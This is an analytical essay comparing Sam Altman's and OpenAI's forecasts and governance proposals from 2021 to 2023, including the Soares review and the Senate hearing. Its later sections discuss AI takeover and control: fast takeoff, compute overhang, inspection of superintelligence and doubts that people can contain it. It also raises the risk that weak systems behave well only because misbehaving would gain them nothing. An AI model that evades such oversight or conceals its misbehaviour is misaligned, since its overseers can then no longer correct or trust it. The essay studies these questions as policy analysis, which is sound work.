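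William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, doubted that the change could spread to the whole economy. He and Korinek discussed Baumol's cost disease, in which services whose productivity hardly rises become relatively more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. Gale's example was the haircut, which takes as long as it did 300 years ago. He thought that healthcare and education, which involve a lot of human contact, would also change more slowly than computing.

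A household might, for example, spend half its money on goods whose prices halve every two years and half on services whose prices stay the same. After ten years the goods would cost 1/32 of their old price, but the whole basket would cost about 52% of its old price. Even if the goods became free, the basket would still cost half as much as before, and Baumol's effect would raise the price of the services. Gale read Altman's title loosely, suggesting that Altman could claim to have been right if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy.

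Altman did not answer this point directly. In the essay, he had listed housing, healthcare and higher education as the things that had become more expensive, and he offered AI doctors and teachers as a remedy for the last two. That remedy works where people want a diagnosis or an explanation. But he also told GovAI's audience that people would still want "the connection to another human" and that he expected this to create new jobs. A machine can't make human company cheaper, so Gale was right to the extent that people are paying for that company.

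Gale also worried about speed. If driverless cars replaced every driver overnight, the disruption would be severe, but drivers could move to other work if the change took many years. Altman accepted that the short-term and medium-term challenges would be "immense". Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he was still warning of "a painful adjustment" over the next few years.

On the tax itself, Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner and agreed with Altman that income tax increasingly falls on work instead of capital. His practical objection was that if the government taxes companies and land, people will move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts, and if it tries to tax those too, it has to value them every year for every person.

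Altman answered that he had picked companies and land for this reason. In a passage he cut from the essay, he had explained that a tax on people's total wealth would be good but too hard to administer. He was willing to give up some fairness to get a tax that worked. A company has a share price, so the government knows what it is worth. Yachts did not bother him, because they don't grow in value and so can't produce runaway fortunes.

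This is a good answer for publicly traded companies but a much weaker one for land, which has no daily price and would supply $5,100 of the $13,600. Altman had suggested using powerful federal assessors, or local valuations that the authorities would revise if sale prices turned out very different. He also conceded that separating the value of land from that of the buildings on it might be too difficult.

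Another participant, Robert Long, asked how the fund would apply to companies that moved abroad, since Altman had proposed "a simple test" based on their American revenue. Altman thought companies already had to report revenue by region. He hoped all countries would one day agree on a single rate, but admitted this was "probably a pipe dream". Gale was more optimistic and considered the international problems solvable.

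Ben Garfinkel asked why the fund should hand out shares and not just money. Gale saw little difference at first, but thought people were more likely to save shares than cash and might build up assets over ten or twenty years. Altman gave a psychological reason. He said someone with $3,000 in cash resents Amazon's founder when the company's value rises by 25%, while someone with a share in Amazon is delighted.

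Altman also clarified what he meant by jobs in response to the audience. He had promised in the essay that "we will discover new jobs". When Markus Anderljung asked whether people would still contribute anything that AI could not, Altman said that the future jobs would look frivolous today and would not be economically necessary, but that people would value them as they value handmade things. This is a stranger prospect than the usual promise that technology creates as many jobs as it destroys. When asked what policy should do if income from labour fell to zero, Gale said he didn't know.

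Two other exchanges covered subjects that the essay leaves out. Jenny Xiao asked about poorer countries, which could no longer catch up by offering cheap labour. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the fund pays only Americans. Altman agreed that "we'll need a very global solution" but didn't offer one. Phil Trammell asked whether it mattered who developed the technology first. Altman said that he spent about ten times as much time on that question as on economics, and that it was the reason OpenAI existed.

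### What Altman revised before ChatGPT

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a system that creates and edits images from written descriptions. Kahn (2022) reported the launch that day in *Move over, Photoshop*, which helps date Altman's undated blog post about the system, *DALL•E 2*. Altman wrote that a decade earlier, the conventional wisdom was that AI would affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and creative work last, if ever. He added, "It now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order."

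This only partly revises the essay, in which Altman had already put legal and medical work five years ahead of assembly-line work. He had therefore reversed the first two steps by March 2021. In 2022 he added that creative work might come before both. The essay makes no prediction about artists or writers, and it puts scientific discovery, the closest it comes to creative work, last.

Altman had once held the older view that he later corrected. Jones (2023) reports in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* that at a conference in 2014, Altman expected computer doctors to be good with numbers. For cases that needed judgment, creativity or empathy, he said, "we are nowhere near any computer system that is any good at this". By 2021 he was predicting that machines would give medical advice and perhaps provide companionship, which call for some judgment and at least the appearance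 of empathy. He gave up his doubts about creativity last. Each time Altman changed his mind, he came to expect machines to do more, and sooner.

In the same post, Altman explained why images were a special case. Copilot, which suggests computer code, made programmers more productive but could not write a full program, whereas DALL·E 2 could produce a "complete work", making it a greater threat to the people who used to do the job. He expected AI to make some jobs "not very relevant" and imagined an "AI office worker" that would take requests in plain language, but he gave no date. He called the launch "a reminder that predictions about AI are very difficult to make". He also wrote, seven months before ChatGPT's release, that OpenAI believed in "incremental deployment strategies".

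Altman became more confident that summer about what AI could contribute to science. In the interview *AI for the Next Era*, which Reid Hoffman's venture capital firm Greylock dates to August 2022, Hoffman asked him what would surprise people. Altman thought the biggest mistake was to believe that language models would only repeat what people had already done and never add to scientific knowledge. He said that AI was already speeding up research through specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and through coding tools that saved scientists time. He expected AI to make a bigger contribution "later".

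None of this strictly contradicts the essay, which predicts that machines will make discoveries themselves some time after 2031. But helping scientists write code also begins the loop in which machines help build better machines, and Altman now described it as already happening.

He may also have shortened his timeline around then. The Decoder's undated article *OpenAI founder Sam Altman sees a big AI revolution within this decade* covers tweets in which he expected an AI revolution to happen, or at least be clearly on the horizon, before the end of the decade. The article probably dates from 2022, because it lists GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 as OpenAI's best-known models and doesn't mention ChatGPT. It is hard to tell whether his view had changed, because "on the horizon" is an easy condition to meet, and in the essay he had already called the world after the revolution "the radically different society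 of the near future".

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman's most specific expectation was about chatbots. He told Hoffman that earlier ones had failed because they were "just too early" and that "now it can work". He expected companies that gave medical advice or taught through a chatbot to become very large, and he thought a language model would soon pose the first serious challenge to Google's search engine.

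## What "Planning for AGI and beyond" expected and what its authors had revised

Six months after Altman told Hoffman that chatbots could finally work, OpenAI had a very popular one, and Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond", a plan for what should follow. It contains fewer concrete predictions than his 2021 essay, but it is more useful as a record of error because it lists several things OpenAI had failed to foresee. One reviewer of a draft also published his comments and Altman's changes, so readers can see where OpenAI became more or less confident as it edited.

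### Expectations without dates

OpenAI gave no date for AGI in the post. It came closest in a footnote, where it wrote that AGI "could happen soon or far in the future", which is as open as the Charter's "uncertain". In the main text it wrote that "our current progress could hit a wall". It also thought planning "in a vacuum" was very hard because most expert predictions had been wrong so far.

OpenAI was more definite about what would happen once AI became powerful, though its wording varied a good deal.

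| What OpenAI expected | Wording |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI makes progress in the world much faster | "we expect" |
| Progress continues after the first AGI | "likely" |
| Progress keeps the pace of the previous decade for a long time | "possibly" |
| An AGI that speeds up its own development brings major changes surprisingly quickly | "it's possible" |
| The final stages of the transition go "pretty quickly", even if it starts slowly | "we expect" |

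The last of these is the boldest, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's wish for a gradual transition. A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped to achieve this by releasing successively stronger systems, but that only works if there is enough time between releases. If people need six months to learn from each system, a final stage that lasts a year allows only two rounds. OpenAI thought that AGI developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at "critical junctures", but it did not describe how they would reach such an agreement or who would recognise the juncture.

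Altman still saw the change as gradual in later years. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that looks back on 2020 to 2025, he wrote that the singularity, the point at which machines transform the world beyond recognition, "happens bit by bit". He thought progress would always look steep to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back.

The post calls AI that can speed up science "a special case" and "perhaps more impactful than everything else", because of the "recursive loop" of the 2021 essay, in which AI helps to build better AI. In 2021 Altman presented the loop as good news about growth, but in 2023 he put it next to a warning about how fast things might move. Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026 that AI agents were already speeding up the company's research, producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. That same weekend,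 OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

### A new definition of AGI

The post defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition Altman added late. The evidence comes from Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* shows that the draft opened with OpenAI's mission and the hope that AGI would be "a tremendous shared triumph", but did not explain what AGI meant. Altman then cut the mention of a triumph and added the definition. He probably meant it as a quick explanation for the general reader, and nothing in the post suggests that he wanted to replace the definition in the Charter.

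Still, AGI could arrive on different dates under the two definitions. The Charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the 2023 definition includes neither condition. Many people would call a program generally smarter than humans if it answered any question better than the best expert, even if it couldn't carry out a month-long project without supervision. But that program would not be AGI under the Charter.

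Suppose a forecaster expects a program that meets the 2023 definition of AGI in eight years, and thinks it will take another four years to make it autonomous and reliable enough to outperform people at most work. She then expects AGI by the Charter's definition in twelve years. If OpenAI had published dates in both texts, an apparent four-year change in its forecast might have come entirely from the change in definition.

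The order could also be reversed. A collection of specialised systems might outperform people at most paid work while remaining worse than people at learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples. Such a collection would meet the Charter's definition but not a strict reading of "generally smarter". The first order seems more likely, because most work requires a good deal of physical labour and persistence as well as intelligence. If so, the new definition brings AGI closer without any technical progress.

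The difference also matters for the assist clause, which OpenAI mentioned in the same post. If the forecaster is right about a rival project, that project would meet the clause's two-year trigger in six years under the 2023 definition, but not for ten years under the Charter's. OpenAI presumably still meant the Charter's definition when it referred to the clause, but someone who read only the post would assume it meant the 2023 one.

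When Altman spoke at a later DealBook Summit, The Verge wrote that he had made AGI sound less grand and that OpenAI now used "superintelligence" for what it used to call AGI. He expected that "maybe not that much changes" in the first couple of years after AGI arrived. That is more plausible if AGI only means systems that are smarter than people than if it means systems that already do most of people's work better than they do.

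### What had surprised OpenAI

The post's two footnotes contain the best evidence in the four texts of what OpenAI's leaders had not foreseen. A copy on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, includes both in full. The first footnote is attached to the statement that society can't and shouldn't stop AGI development forever. In it, OpenAI wrote that it seemed to have received "lots of gifts relative to what we expected earlier", and gave three examples.

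"Planning for AGI and beyond" described several developments as better than OpenAI had expected. AGI seemed to need huge amounts of computing power, so the world would know who was working on it. One danger also looked less likely than before. OpenAI had once imagined AGI emerging from "hyper-evolved RL agents competing with each other", which might evolve intelligence in a way that nobody could really observe. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI also wrote that "almost no one predicted" so much progress on language models that learn from humanity's preferences and writing.

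The last two examples pass the test for hindsight because earlier sources support them. In 2018, Brockman's main example for Congress was OpenAI Five, a system that learned by playing against itself, rather than a language model. In 2021, Altman admitted to Wang that large models had surprised OpenAI.

Language models looked like good news for safety because a model that has read a large part of what people have written contains a lot of information about what they value, whereas an agent that has only competed against other agents need not. But a model can represent human values accurately without acting on them, and OpenAI did not argue that language models would act on them. The three examples in the footnote are all pleasant surprises, and it lists nothing that had turned out more dangerous than expected.

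The second footnote describes two of OpenAI's own mistakes. OpenAI wrote that at its founding it had underestimated how much scaling would matter. Once it saw that scaling was critical, it also saw that it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit, so it created a new structure. This account fits the founders' modest spending plans in 2015. Fast Company later reported Altman's similar admission that the founders hadn't seen how much capital they would need.

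OpenAI also wrote that it had been wrong about openness. It had "pivoted from thinking we should release everything" to working out how to share access and benefits safely, though it still planned to publish some of its models' code and expected to release "more exciting things" that way. The change must have begun by April 2018, when OpenAI predicted in the Charter that it would publish less, although the phrase "we now believe we were wrong" makes it sound recent. April 2018 was less than two and a half years after OpenAI was founded and almost five years before "Planning for AGI and beyond".

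The footnotes don't mention a more recent surprise, the success of ChatGPT. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, from a month before the post, the journalist Connie Loizos asked him why ChatGPT and DALL·E had surprised people so much. "I genuinely don't know," he replied, although he had thought about it a lot. In 2022 OpenAI misjudged how people would react to technology it already had, whereas its failure in 2015 was not foreseeing a technical trend.

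### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

The first footnote also describes four possible futures, in which the time until AGI is short or long and the takeoff that follows is slow or fast. According to the footnote, "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. This is a judgement about safety, not a forecast, and "many of us" suggests that some colleagues disagreed.

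A slow takeoff is easier to defend than short timelines, since it gives researchers more time to find problems and society more time to adapt. OpenAI wanted short timelines too. It thought that coordination between developers would be easier if AGI came soon, and that a slow takeoff would be more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

A compute overhang is existing computing power that AI developers are not yet using to its full effect. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years and everyone stopped working on AGI for ten, the same budget would buy 32 times as much when work resumed. A developer who then found the right method could immediately build a much larger system, or run many more copies of it, and the jump in ability could be sudden. If developers had kept going, they would have used each increase as it came.

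This argument confused some of the people who discussed the post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. One reader pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to increase their spending, so the overhang would be large. Another replied that OpenAI must have been thinking of a deliberate delay, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader then distinguished the case where developers work steadily for ten years before succeeding from the case where they stop for ten years and succeed soon afterwards. OpenAI's argument works much better against the second case, and gives little reason to fear a timeline that is long only because the problem is hard.

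*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the argument more carefully. It concedes that, for the same takeoff speed, a longer wait looks strictly better because it leaves more time to prepare. Its argument for short timelines therefore depends on a slow takeoff being more likely if AGI comes soon. It also suggests that the current leading companies may find it easier to cooperate on safety than the companies or states that would replace them if they slowed down.

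Some invented numbers show how much this has to explain. Suppose that with short timelines a slow takeoff ends well 70% of the time and a fast one 30%, and that extra preparation raises both figures by ten points if timelines are long. If short timelines make a slow takeoff 70% likely, the overall chance of a good outcome is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

With long timelines and a chance *q* of a slow takeoff, it is

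0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.4*q*

The two are equal when *q* is 45%, so short timelines are safer only if waiting would cut the chance of a slow takeoff from 70% to below 45%. OpenAI offered no estimate of this effect, so the argument shows only that waiting has a drawback.

The coordination argument has a more immediate problem. One LessWrong reader accepted that short timelines might help developers coordinate, but thought ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between them. If so, OpenAI had brought AGI closer while making cooperation harder. Another reader asked why Altman would later raise money for AI chip manufacturing if he was worried about an overhang. New chips add to an overhang only if developers leave them unused, so that objection is weaker than it looks. A third doubted that OpenAI was pursuing short timelines at all, since in its GPT-4 paper it described postponing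 that model's release to reduce acceleration.

### What changed between the draft and the post

Altman thanked ten people by name for reviewing drafts, including Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and two executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Because so many people commented, we can't assume that Altman made a particular change in response to Soares, even if it matches one of his comments. Soares also withheld some of the draft at Altman's request.

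Altman moved the warning that progress could "hit a wall". In the draft it came straight after the mission, before the list of AGI's possible benefits. In the published post it comes after both the benefits and the risks, as an aside in a sentence about OpenAI's principles. OpenAI had not become more certain that AGI was possible, since it kept both the warning and the words "if AGI is successfully created". But the opening of the published post, read alone, sounds more confident. Altman also promised more in the opening, adding that AGI could help discover knowledge "that changes the limits of possibility" after Soares had called the draft an understatement.

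A more important revision changed one word. In the draft, OpenAI wanted to release less powerful systems to "avoid" a "one shot to get it right" scenario, in which there is no recovering from the first serious mistake. Soares commented that releasing weak systems would not help to avoid this. In the published version, OpenAI wanted to "minimize" such scenarios. It thereby admitted that some might remain whatever it released, but it did not change the policy or plan anything extra for them.

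Altman had argued that progress on safety and on capabilities often goes together, and Soares replied that capabilities had traditionally run far ahead. In the published post, Altman added that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases", which amounts to an admission that the ratio in early 2023 was too low. But OpenAI didn't explain how to measure the ratio, and a rising ratio is a weak standard. If safety advances by 1 unit while capabilities advance by 10, and the next year they advance by 3 and 20, the ratio has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, but the yearly shortfall has grown from 9 units to 17.

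One addition narrowed a promise. OpenAI wrote in the draft that if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, "we would significantly change our plans". Soares found this too vague and asked for more detail, and Altman added "around continuous deployment". The published sentence covers only how OpenAI releases models, while the draft could also have covered a decision to stop training stronger ones.

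Altman did not change the draft's forecasts about takeoff, which described the first AGI as a point on a continuum, AI that accelerates science, and quick final stages. Soares agreed with all of them. Altman's edits mostly changed how much OpenAI claimed for its methods of making AGI safe. Soares's impression was that Altman had reworded sentences "so as to admit more models" of the future, sometimes including Soares's, without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

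### Where Soares disagreed

Soares welcomed several parts of the post, including the promise to act as if the risks were existential, meaning they could destroy humanity. He mainly objected to the idea that releasing systems one after another would make the transition gradual. He expected a sharp change in what AI could do, regardless of how OpenAI had released its earlier models.

This disagreement depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. If they do, OpenAI can find and correct each kind of failure while it is still harmless. But a system might behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly, and then OpenAI would learn little from it about its successors. OpenAI's experience with products supports the first view for ordinary problems such as false answers and misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about the systems Soares was worried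 about, which would be smarter than the people testing them.

He also objected to OpenAI's wish to share access to AGI and control over it widely, though he agreed about sharing the benefits. He guessed that an early AGI could give its owner a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and compared equal access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". He thought wide access would become important only after the period of greatest danger had passed. OpenAI saw wide access as a protection because it expected sharing to decentralise power. Both arguments can be right about different systems, since a chatbot is less dangerous to share than a system that works as a weapon. The post does not specify when a system would become too dangerous to share widely.

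Soares rejected the idea that safety work has to wait for more capable models. He wrote that if progress on capabilities stopped at once, researchers would have many years of catching up to do, for example on understanding how existing models work inside. His argument is compatible with OpenAI's claim that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, but it makes that claim a poor reason to build still more capable ones before researchers have learned what they can from those they have.

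Soares was equally doubtful about OpenAI's plan to use AI to help with alignment research, which he thought would not work unless the early systems were already very well aligned. His colleague Rob Bensinger had earlier summarised this kind of plan as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Soares disagreed with the plan then too, but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. Altman deleted a sentence near the end of the draft that referred back to the plan. He kept the plan elsewhere in the post, so the deletion is not evidence that Soares had persuaded him.

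In blunter follow-up comments, Soares wrote that OpenAI seemed unlikely to live up to the post's "admirable phrases" and was on track "to get everyone killed". The blogger Scott Alexander was also suspicious of promises to become careful later. His Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to deal with climate change at some indefinite point in the future.

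Soares had hoped that his comments would start a back-and-forth with Altman, and wrote that he had failed. The closest thing to a public reply came in March 2023, when Altman discussed takeoff speeds and "one shot" scenarios on the *Sam Altman* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to a listener's notes, *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*, he placed himself in the quadrant with short timelines and a slow takeoff, and admitted that fast takeoffs scared him. He thought it was time to increase technical work on alignment, and acknowledged that people in AI safety disliked how quickly OpenAI released its products. In those notes, he does not explain why experience with weak systems would prepare anyone for a sudden jump.

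### Four new proposals

Four ideas in the post appear in neither the Charter nor the 2021 essay. OpenAI gave no numbers for any of them.

- Independent audits before a release. OpenAI thought it important that "efforts like ours" submit to these, and promised to discuss them in more detail later in 2023. This is the only deadline in the post.
- Independent review before training begins. OpenAI wrote only that this "may be important" at some point. Such a review could prevent harms that an audit before release would come too late to stop, such as the theft of a dangerous model that the developer was still testing.
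- A limit on the growth of computing power used to create new models, which the most advanced developers would agree among themselves. This would restrict the speed of growth, not the final amount. At the rate Brockman reported in 2018, a doubling every three and a half months, the largest training runs grew about elevenfold a year. If developers agreed to double only once a year, the same increase would take almost three and a half years.
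- Government insight into training runs above a certain scale. This proposal relies on the first "gift" in the footnotes, that nobody can build AGI without a conspicuous amount of computing power. If better methods let developers train equally capable models with less, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to see them.

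## What "Governance of superintelligence" expected within ten years

"Governance of superintelligence", which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published in May 2023, opens by calling it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much work as one of the largest corporations. It asked for much stronger controls than OpenAI had suggested in February, when the company gave no date and proposed audits, a limit on the growth of computing power and government insight into large training runs.

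None of the three earlier texts gives a date for systems of this kind. Altman's 2021 dates were for particular tasks, such as reading legal documents, and he expected AI to do "almost everything" only in the decades after 2031.

The signatories did not explain why they were now willing to give a period of ten years. One reason may have been GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model so far, which it had released in March. They may also have thought that no government would set up an agency to deal with a danger that had no date. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a critical commentary from the same week, points out that OpenAI's blog had never used the word "superintelligence" before 2023, and asks whether a few months of progress justified the change. It also notes that Altman had written two posts about fearing and regulating such machines in February 2015. His concern therefore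 predated OpenAI, though the ten-year period was new.

### What "conceivable" commits the signatories to

"Governance of superintelligence" made a very weak forecast when it called it conceivable that such systems would arrive within ten years. People with quite different timelines could honestly have said the same. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, someone whose median is 20 years gives the systems a 29% chance of arriving within ten. For a median of 50 years the figure is 13%, and for 100 years it is about 7%.

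The signatories must still have thought the chance large enough to plan for, since they wanted an international agency and wrote that now was "a good time to start thinking" about one. A chance of a few per cent may be enough when the danger is existential. The sentence is best read as a premise for planning, and readers can't tell from it whether they thought the chance was 5% or 60%.

It is also unclear whether the ten-year timeframe referred to AGI or superintelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge considered this ambiguity intentional. It argued that superintelligence within ten years was too soon even by optimists' standards, and that AGI by 2033 was a reasonable reading. The post's wording supports that reading, because exceeding experts in most domains is close to both of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, and superintelligence is supposed to be "dramatically more capable" than that. But the rest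 of the post is about superintelligence, so a casual reader will assume the timeframe is too.

The sentence also joins two conditions, either of which could be met without the other. A system might beat the experts but cost so much to run that it did little work, or large numbers of mediocre systems might together produce as much as a huge company. "AI systems" could also mean one developer's systems or all those in the world. A corporation with a million employees has well under a thousandth of the world's workers, so matching its output would be a modest achievement for all AI systems combined but a remarkable one for a single developer's.

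The press left out most of these distinctions. CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* called the sentence "Altman's prediction" and reported that he thought stopping superintelligence was impossible, whereas the signatories had called stopping it "unintuitively risky and difficult".

### The three proposals

"Governance of superintelligence" suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Brockman had given Congress similar advice in 2018, when he said that AGI projects should be able to combine. Alternatively, developers could agree to limit the yearly growth in the capability of the most advanced AI, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

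A limit on capability is closer to what matters than the limit on computing power that OpenAI suggested in February, because better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power. But capability is much harder to measure. A model that improves from 80% to 90% on a test has raised its score by an eighth and halved its errors, and either figure could count as its growth for the year. Developers also can't be sure how capable a model is until they have trained it.

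The Algorithmic Bridge raised the further problem that a cap could build up an overhang. Brockman had defended OpenAI's gradual releases in an April talk by warning of this danger, as OpenAI had in its February post. Suppose developers could make their systems four times as capable every year by some agreed measure, but the cap allows them only to double. After three years the systems would be 8 times as capable as at the start, when they could have been 64 times as capable. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could make an eightfold jump. The cap might still be worth having, but the longer it lasted, the more dangerous its collapse would be.

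"Governance of superintelligence" proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. The power to require audits went beyond OpenAI's position in February, when it had wanted developers to submit to them.

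"Governance of superintelligence" expressed hope that tracking computing power and energy use would make an international agency feasible. Companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, then individual countries could impose them, and the agency would come last. It would deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The nuclear comparison has limits. The IAEA's founders knew what a bomb was, whereas superintelligence is hypothetical. The Algorithmic Bridge also doubted that people could contain something far cleverer than themselves, and compared the attempt to a cat hiding from its owner under the couch with its tail showing. This is a good objection to inspecting a finished superintelligence, but a weaker one to inspecting the companies that might build it, because their data centres and staff are fairly ordinary.

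The third proposal, research on making superintelligence safe, takes up two sentences. The signatories called this an "open research question" that they and others were working hard on. They gave no method or deadline until OpenAI announced a new team in July.

None of the three binds OpenAI. OpenAI came closest to a commitment near the end of the post, where it wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. It admitted that it did not know how to arrange this and said "we plan to experiment" with ways of doing it.

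### The exemption, and why OpenAI would not stop

"Governance of superintelligence" proposed letting companies and open-source projects build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies, and cautioned that applying the same standards to weaker models would "water down" the focus on the dangerous ones. It did not say where the threshold should lie, but by this reasoning everything OpenAI was selling in May 2023 fell below it.

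Altman had been more specific six days earlier in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what the law should cover. Altman said that an amount of computing power would be the easiest threshold to set, though it would have to change as methods improved. He preferred to list dangerous capabilities. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that could help create new biological agents, or one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence" what a person does or believes.

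The second example is hard to reconcile with the exemption. Altman had already told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, so GPT-4 might have needed a licence if the example were taken literally. He was answering off the cuff and had first offered to send a more thoughtful list. But the exchange shows how much the exemption depends on where the threshold is set, which the post leaves open.

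"Governance of superintelligence" gave two reasons for building superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders expected it to bring astonishing growth and a better quality of life. They also argued that preventing it would be very hard, because the potential benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of developers is growing quickly, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They thought stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

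This is in some tension with the inspectorate, because an agency that could find every project above a threshold to license it could also find the same projects to forbid them. Falling costs would make both licensing and forbidding harder. If the cost of a billion-dollar training run halved every two years, it would be about $31 million after ten years and about $1 million after twenty, and inspectors would have to watch far more people.

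A permanent ban has to work forever, while an inspectorate may only need to work until researchers know how to make these systems safe. So the argument gives some reason to reject a permanent ban, but much less reason to reject a delay of several years, which would need the same kind of monitoring as the signatories' own cap on capability.

Altman had given senators different reasons for rejecting a pause. About 27,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he also said he would not know what to do when a pause ended. He wanted safety standards that a model must pass, "not a calendar-clock pause". He did expect OpenAI to one day find something it didn't understand and have to stop.

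### The dates given in May and July 2023

| Date | Who | What was to come | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Altman, to the Senate | AGI | "this may take a long time. I'm not sure" |
| 16 May | Altman, later in the hearing | More capable systems | "maybe not super far" |
| 22 May | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | AI that exceeds experts in most domains and does the work of a huge company | "conceivable" within ten years |
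| 5 July | Sutskever and Jan Leike | Superintelligence | "could arrive this decade" |
| 5 July | Sutskever and Leike | A solution to the core technical problems of aligning it | Goal: within four years |

The first three entries are consistent but differ greatly in emphasis. In the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and supposed he might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the committee what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Six days later he signed a post that explicitly mentioned existential risk.

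Marcus also gave senators a longer timeline than Altman's. He said AI was "not that close" to AGI and suggested 50 years, though only as a supposition.

Altman was more consistent about what he wanted regulators to do. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) calls for licensing or registration of models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities" and for governments to examine international oversight. OpenAI's website dates it 22 June, but it was for the May hearing. At the hearing, he told senators that the licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. He also cited the IAEA as a precedent and argued that an American-led standard could work because few companies could make the necessary chips. His testimony therefore already included the main proposals in the May post, but not the ten-year period.

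On 5 July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team led by Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. They wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive within the decade. In six weeks, the period in OpenAI's public statements had shrunk from ten years to about six and a half, and the forecast was now clearly about superintelligence. Still, "could" is as weak as "conceivable", and Sutskever, who signed both texts, may not have changed his view. In a footnote, they said they were very uncertain about the speed of progress and had chosen to focus on superintelligence rather than AGI because it was the harder target.

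The four-year goal was a research target, with a deadline that Leike gave as "mid-2027" in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. To finish by mid-2027, the team would need that researcher some time earlier, so OpenAI was working on the assumption that AI could do at least one demanding scientific job about as well as people within four years. The team admitted that it might not succeed, but none of the four main texts contains as bold a claim about when AI could do expert research.

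OpenAI also committed 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. The commitment did not cover computing power it acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 1.25% of the 2027 stock. OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year.

### Was a corporation the right comparison?

One reader who discussed the post online thought the corporation comparison was a euphemism. He thought OpenAI's leaders believed in something much larger, and suggested they could have described systems that quickly make as much scientific and economic progress as would take thousands of years at today's rate. He wondered if they had avoided this because they feared nobody would take them seriously.

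An OpenAI employee who had given feedback on the post replied that they did not love the comparison either, but denied that it was a euphemism. The employee said the signatories were trying one of many ways to convey how much was at stake. Large corporations are extremely powerful, the employee argued, and most people would find it "pretty crazy" to hear that computers might soon match them. The employee added that a company does not play down its product by likening it to nuclear weapons. The reader was unconvinced, and said he did not believe the signatories themselves considered the comparison to corporations a reasonable description of superintelligence.

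Much of this dispute depends on the ambiguity in the opening sentence. Doing the work of one large company would be modest for a superintelligence, but striking for AI by 2033. This stage would also be brief. If the cost of running the systems halved every year, a developer who could afford one such "corporation" could afford 32 five years later for the same money, even if the systems had not improved.

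### Did the threshold suit OpenAI?

The Algorithmic Bridge's author suspected that, because existing regulators could deal with current problems, only the prospect of superintelligence gave a reason to create a new agency, one "which OpenAI could influence". The threshold gives this suspicion some support. It would have exempted OpenAI's products at the time from licences and audits, while a rival would have faced the full requirements just as its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's best.

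At the hearing, Marcus described a similar danger, regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but mainly keep out small companies that can't afford to comply. Hawley thought agencies usually came under the control of the industries they regulated, and preferred to let people sue AI companies.

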